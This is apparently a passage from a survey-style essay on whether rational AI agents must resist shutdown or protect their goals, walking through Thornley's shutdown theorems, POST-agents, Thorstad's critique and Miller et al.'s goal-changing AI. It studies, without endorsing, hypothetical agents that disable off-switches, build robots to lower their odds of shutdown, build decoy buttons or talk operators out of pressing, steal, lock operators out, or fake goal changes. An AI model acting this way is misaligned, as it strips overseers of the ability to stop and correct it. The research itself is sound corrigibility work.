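A developer might also try to give an agent preferences about its own actions. Suppose an unrestricted trading program is designed only to maximize profit. We could build a second program that copies the first one's legal trades and makes no trade otherwise. Its utility is 1 when it follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't. Nobody can money-pump it into acting against its preferences, and unlike the twitching robot, it does something useful. If the unrestricted program makes £100 a day, £6 of it from illegal trades, the law-abiding one makes about £94.

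Developers can also limit an agent's options from the start, as they do with chess programs, which search only legal moves. Most customers would probably prefer agents with such limits. A company doesn't want its bookkeeping program to break the law, even to achieve a goal the company shares.

Preferences like these limit how an agent acquires resources, but they don't stop it from acquiring them. If the unrestricted program would buy more computers to trade faster, and buying them is legal, the program that copies it will buy them too. The argument from instrumental convergence to disaster usually depends on the agent taking what it wants by force or fraud. This agent won't do that if it can recognise force and fraud. But a very capable program might find trades that are legal and still ruinous for everyone else.

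Tarsney discusses preferences about actions only briefly. He grants that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might turn it down in any situation, so no goal would be certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as to be averse to it, so on balance it may still lean towards power. This reply is weaker when developers train the aversion into a system.

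Such training is difficult partly because a firm learns its profits every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Training the unrestricted program first and then a law-abiding copy also takes two training runs, and somebody has to keep the unrestricted program under control in the meantime. Researchers have tried a different method, MONA, which rewards an agent for its current step and for an overseer's opinion of that step, but not for what happens later.

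Competition may affect whether developers make their programs obey the law. A firm could probably survive giving up £6 in every £100 to avoid illegal trades. If those trades brought in £60 in every £100, a law-abiding program would have trouble competing unless somebody enforced the law against its rivals.

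## Must such an agent resist shutdown or changes to its goals?

Suppose a program runs a small factory and values nothing except the bolts it makes. It expects to make 100 more if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off, and it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will. It can disable the switch, but this would take time and cost it one bolt. The averages are

leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

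disable it: 100 − 1 = 99.

If the program ranks its options by the average number of bolts, it will disable the switch, and it would still do so if this meant losing fewer than 50 bolts. If it had this information and left the switch alone, it would be choosing the option it ranks lower.

But this result depends on the program's preferences. In the table, only those preferences change, while the chances and the cost stay the same.

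| What the program values | Leave the switch alone | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Bolts it makes itself | 50 | 99 |
| Bolts from any machine, when a replacement would also make 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Bolts it makes itself, but blocking its operators is as bad as losing 60 | 50 | 39 |
| Only the 5 bolts it can make before the operators decide | 5 | 4 |

All four programs are equally rational, and only the first disables the switch. But the program that dislikes blocking its operators would also disable the switch if it expected to make enough bolts. If it expected to make 1,000, leaving the switch alone would be worth 500 and disabling it would be worth 1,000 − 1 − 60 = 939.

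Some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism in experiments, but that doesn't tell us whether a rational agent has to.

### Three theorems about an off-switch

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves three theorems that show why this is hard.

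In the first, an agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, wants a higher chance of whatever it prefers, and has no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause it if it prefers to shut down.

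A fixed bonus for being off can make the agent indifferent to shutdown, but only while the bonus equals what the agent expects to gain by running. Suppose the factory's program expects to make 100 bolts, and its designers set the bonus at exactly 100 bolts. If a new order then raised its expected output to 101, it would have an incentive to keep running, and if a broken machine cut its expected output to 99, it would have an incentive to switch itself off.

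Thornley's second theorem shows that this problem arises for any agent whose preferences are complete and transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. In his example, an agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long run. If it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent between each short run and at most one of the long runs. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, so it must prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of them.

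By the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and considers a day without facts no better or worse than being off. Then it would give up the 50 facts today to avoid being off tomorrow. Designers can't remove the problem by making the agent care only about the next moment, because patience also makes an agent useful.

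Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block someone's path to the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one.

### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once somebody asks it to.

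A request to stop also gives the agent information. Suppose the bolt program cares about people's safety too, and considers a serious accident as bad as losing 10,000 bolts. If it thinks continuing to run has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an accident, continuing is worth 100 − 10 = 90 bolts to it, so it would rather run. If its operators urgently ask it to stop, it may raise that estimate to 5 per cent. Continuing is now worth 100 − 500 = −400 bolts, so it would rather stop.

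Thorstad considers shutdown as a way to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. An agent could fall well short of always doing what people want and still stop if they emphatically warned it of such a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions about every advanced AI system. But the warning works only if the agent cares about the catastrophe or about the people warning it, and an off-switch matters most when training has failed to make the agent care about either.

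### No preference about how long it runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes keeping agents shutdownable by training them to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Thornley calls them POST-agents, after "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST-agent that makes bolts, for example, prefers making 100 bolts in a one-day run to making 99 in the same time. But it has no preference between any one-day run and any two-day run, however many bolts it makes in either. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

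He adds a principle to conclude from this that the agent will leave the switch alone. Suppose a shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you won't pay the assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between runs of different lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely.

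Suppose disabling the factory's switch would cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The program can compare its options at each length:

- If it shuts down early, it makes no bolts whichever option it chose.
- If it runs on, it makes 100 bolts if it left the switch alone and 99 if it disabled it.

The POST-agent leaves the switch alone because doing so is better at one length and no worse at the other, even though disabling it would yield about 98 bolts on average instead of 50.

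This looks like self-defeat, and comparing outcomes one by one can go wrong. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely, and you would rather pay and find it intact than keep the money and find it smashed. Thornley points out that the POST-agent has no preference of that kind, since it doesn't prefer 99 bolts from a long run to no bolts from a short one. It therefore gives up nothing it prefers when it leaves the switch alone, and it satisfies the weak rationality assumption.

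The argument requires the agent to assign some probability to every length under both options. If disabling the switch were certain to work, as in the original example, the POST-agent would have no preference between disabling it and leaving it alone, so the agent might disable the switch at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent will never be certain about this, because if it were, no later evidence could change its mind. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an early shutdown would be enough for his argument.

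The argument that a POST-agent won't resist shutdown also assumes that resisting would leave it worse off in some way. If the best site for a new factory happens to be on top of the only off-switch, the agent may build there. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

### Useful, reckless and stable?

A POST-agent can still plan ahead. Thornley adds further conditions under which it maximises expected utility as if it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any given moment. It would give up $1 today to earn its user $3 tomorrow, just as someone who thought he couldn't change the date of his death might still save for next year.

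Thorstad thinks the proposal sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. A trained POST-agent presses the button about half the time. It would still press only about half the time if the extra steps let it collect a thousand more coins, so there is no limit to how much it can lose compared with an agent that always presses. But an operator who wants the coins can often leave the agent running, so the loss matters most when the agent is better placed than its operator to know that it should continue.

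Recklessness seems a more serious problem. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. Honest work gives it a 99 per cent chance of staying switched on and earning another $100, while theft gives it a 1 per cent chance. Honest work brings in $100 on average and theft brings in $3, but the POST-agent steals, because stealing is worth a dollar more whether or not it stays on. Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike theft. This works if the first theft doesn't do irreparable harm.

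The agent can also resist shutdown indirectly. Suppose it has earned $2, and a coin toss will decide whether running for another day is worth $3 or nothing. If the day is worth nothing, nobody will shut the agent down before it. If the day is worth $3, there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody will. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that will cut this chance to 20 per cent. If we count only the cases in which the agent runs through the extra day, the robot raises its average total from $2.50 to $3.33. If the agent is shut down earlier, its total is $2 with or without the robot. So the agent builds the robot if it costs little enough. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but notes that the agent must be able to commit itself before it sees how the coin lands, because afterwards it has no reason to pay for resistance.

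The same pattern makes POST-agents violate the independence axiom. Their preferential gaps needn't expose them to money pumps if they stick to their plans, but they might change their preferences to protect themselves from money pumps that exploit the independence violations. Thornley concedes some risk of this, though he expects such a change to have significant downsides for the agent and to be easy for people to notice.

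To judge the proposal, we need to know whether training can produce these preferences. Thornley and his colleagues have an agent attempt the same kind of task many times and reduce its reward when it repeats a length it has already chosen. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do the task as well as it can. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tried this on four language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (2026).

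In one of their test questions, a model is writing a legal brief and can spend some of its time making a later shutdown more likely. This would lower the brief's score by two points no matter when shutdown came, but raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. Across such questions, the share of answers in which models accepted such a loss to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after ordinary training. The researchers had rerun the experiments with the options in random order after finding that the order had partly caused their earlier results. The models were answering short written questions, so this is only weak evidence about an agent that could disable its own off switch.

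### Whose preferences are incomplete?

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants and learns what that is from the person's choices. Although the title seems to support Thornley's proposal, the paper uses incomplete preferences differently, because they belong to the person.

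Suppose somebody can't rank two answers from a chatbot, but the company training it makes her pick one. She may pick the first answer today and the second tomorrow. An AI that assumes she can rank any two options will conclude that she makes mistakes, and it may become less likely to let her overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the AI to allow for options she can't compare and to account for its uncertainty about what she wants.

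They handle shutdown separately, by giving the instruction absolute priority over the task. The robot first checks which options obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If its operator tells it to stop, no number of bolts can justify carrying on. If she tells it to continue, it has no reason to switch itself off. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, but an agent can violate that axiom without suffering a sure loss.

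The bolt program that disliked blocking its operators would still block them if enough bolts were at stake. Giving obedience absolute priority removes that weakness, but the priority must also rule out preventing the operator from giving instructions. Otherwise the robot could obey every instruction it received and still lock her out of the control room. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot would find it hard to learn such a priority from examples of people's choices.

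### Bolts today, screws tomorrow

An agent with no preference about when it shuts down may still prefer to keep its goals. Suppose the factory's operators plan to change a POST-agent's goal from making bolts to making screws at noon, then let it run until evening. It will run equally long either way, but it will make fewer bolts if they change its goal. It therefore prefers to keep its current goal, and might spend resources to prevent the change. Thornley's plan is to shut such an agent down before retraining it.

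*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates the usual argument that agents protect their goals with an AI that wants to make paperclips and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. The only standard it currently has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips made. It will make more paperclips if it goes on wanting them, so it keeps its goal. Letting someone else replace the goal would also be bad by its current standard, because its future self would stop making paperclips.

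This argument doesn't apply to an agent whose goal already allows for a change of plan. If a program's goal is to make whatever its owner most recently ordered, it can switch from bolts to screws without changing that goal. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an AI whose goal is to do one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Such an AI needn't change its goal when it finds a proof.

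### When does the agent go wrong?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that dropping a goal isn't a failure of instrumental rationality. Predictions that AI systems will protect their goals, they say, rely only on the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends, not on a requirement to have good reasons for those ends. But an agent can fail to take the means to a goal only while it has that goal, so it doesn't violate the requirement by dropping the goal.

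A man who decides in January to quit smoking may decide in March that he would rather smoke. When he then buys a packet, he isn't neglecting any goal he still has. He may have been foolish to change his mind, but that is a criticism of his goals.

The argument works less well if the change of goal begins with a choice. Suppose that in January, while the man still wants to quit, a hypnotist offers to remove that wish. He knows that he would then smoke for the rest of his life, and he would gain nothing else from the treatment. If he accepts, he acts against an aim he has at that moment. The bolt program can face the same kind of choice:

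1. At nine o'clock, it wants bolts and can accept or refuse an alteration that would make it want screws.
2. From ten o'clock, it pursues whichever goal it then has.

If the program refuses, it will make 100 bolts, and if it accepts, it will make none. It still wants bolts at nine o'clock, so accepting is worse by the standards it has when it chooses. The weak rationality assumption therefore rules out accepting, as long as the program foresees the result and gets nothing in return.

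A program that drops its goal of making bolts at the moment it lets somebody stop it never acts against a goal it still has. But that program has given up the goal, so it isn't an example of one that still wants to make bolts and knowingly lets somebody stop it.

Another defence of goal preservation appeals to morality. Someone who thinks murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a drug that would make him want to commit it. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one of its authors accepts that an agent with such a belief might have a reason to keep its goals, but points out that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't assume moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral facts. Defenders of the thesis therefore can't rely on moral realism here. The nine o'clock argument doesn't depend on it, because that argument concerns only the number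 of bolts.

The timing problem shows that rationality alone doesn't keep an agent's goals fixed. A system could lose a goal through further training, or stop caring about it, without ever choosing something worse by its own standards. Even an agent that foresees such a change may have no reason to prevent it. An agent that cares only about the bolt it is making now doesn't care what it will want tomorrow. If an agent does care about future bolts, but there is only a 2 per cent chance of a change that would mean 100 fewer of them, the expected loss is two bolts, so it has no reason to give up three to protect the goal.

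### Changing goals to win trust

An agent can sometimes serve its present goals best by replacing them. As we saw earlier, people can benefit from a temper or a conscience that others can detect, and Miller and colleagues apply this idea to an AI that can rewrite its own goals. In one example, the AI promises a person called Alice a reward if she cooperates.

Suppose Alice's cooperation would bring the AI ten paperclips, and giving her the promised reward would leave it with three fewer. Once she has cooperated, the AI will have ten if it breaks its promise and seven if it keeps it. Alice can see this, so she doesn't cooperate and the AI gets nothing. But suppose the AI first changes its goals so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing five paperclips. Breaking the promise would then be worth 10 − 5 = 5 to it, and keeping it would be worth 7. If Alice can see the change, she cooperates,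 and the AI ends up with seven paperclips instead of none, which is better even by its original goals.

An AI might also change its goals to avoid being switched off. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making AI that realises its programmers will probably switch it off. Suppose it expects to make 100 paperclips if left on and none if switched off. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of being switched off, it can expect to make ten on average. If it comes to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' wishes, they may leave it on, and it might make 60, so even an AI that wants only paperclips can have a good reason to change its goals.

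Miller and colleagues list three conditions that usually have to hold for an AI to change its own goals. It must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part. If others couldn't observe them, the AI would do better to pretend its goals had changed. An AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to bargain, while fierce competition among many AIs might push them all towards nearly the same goals. A good reputation can sometimes take the place of a change in goals, but people may trust an agent's reputation less if it can rewrite its goals.

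In the story, the AI eventually becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that would restore the old goal, so it uses a lot of computing power to search for one.
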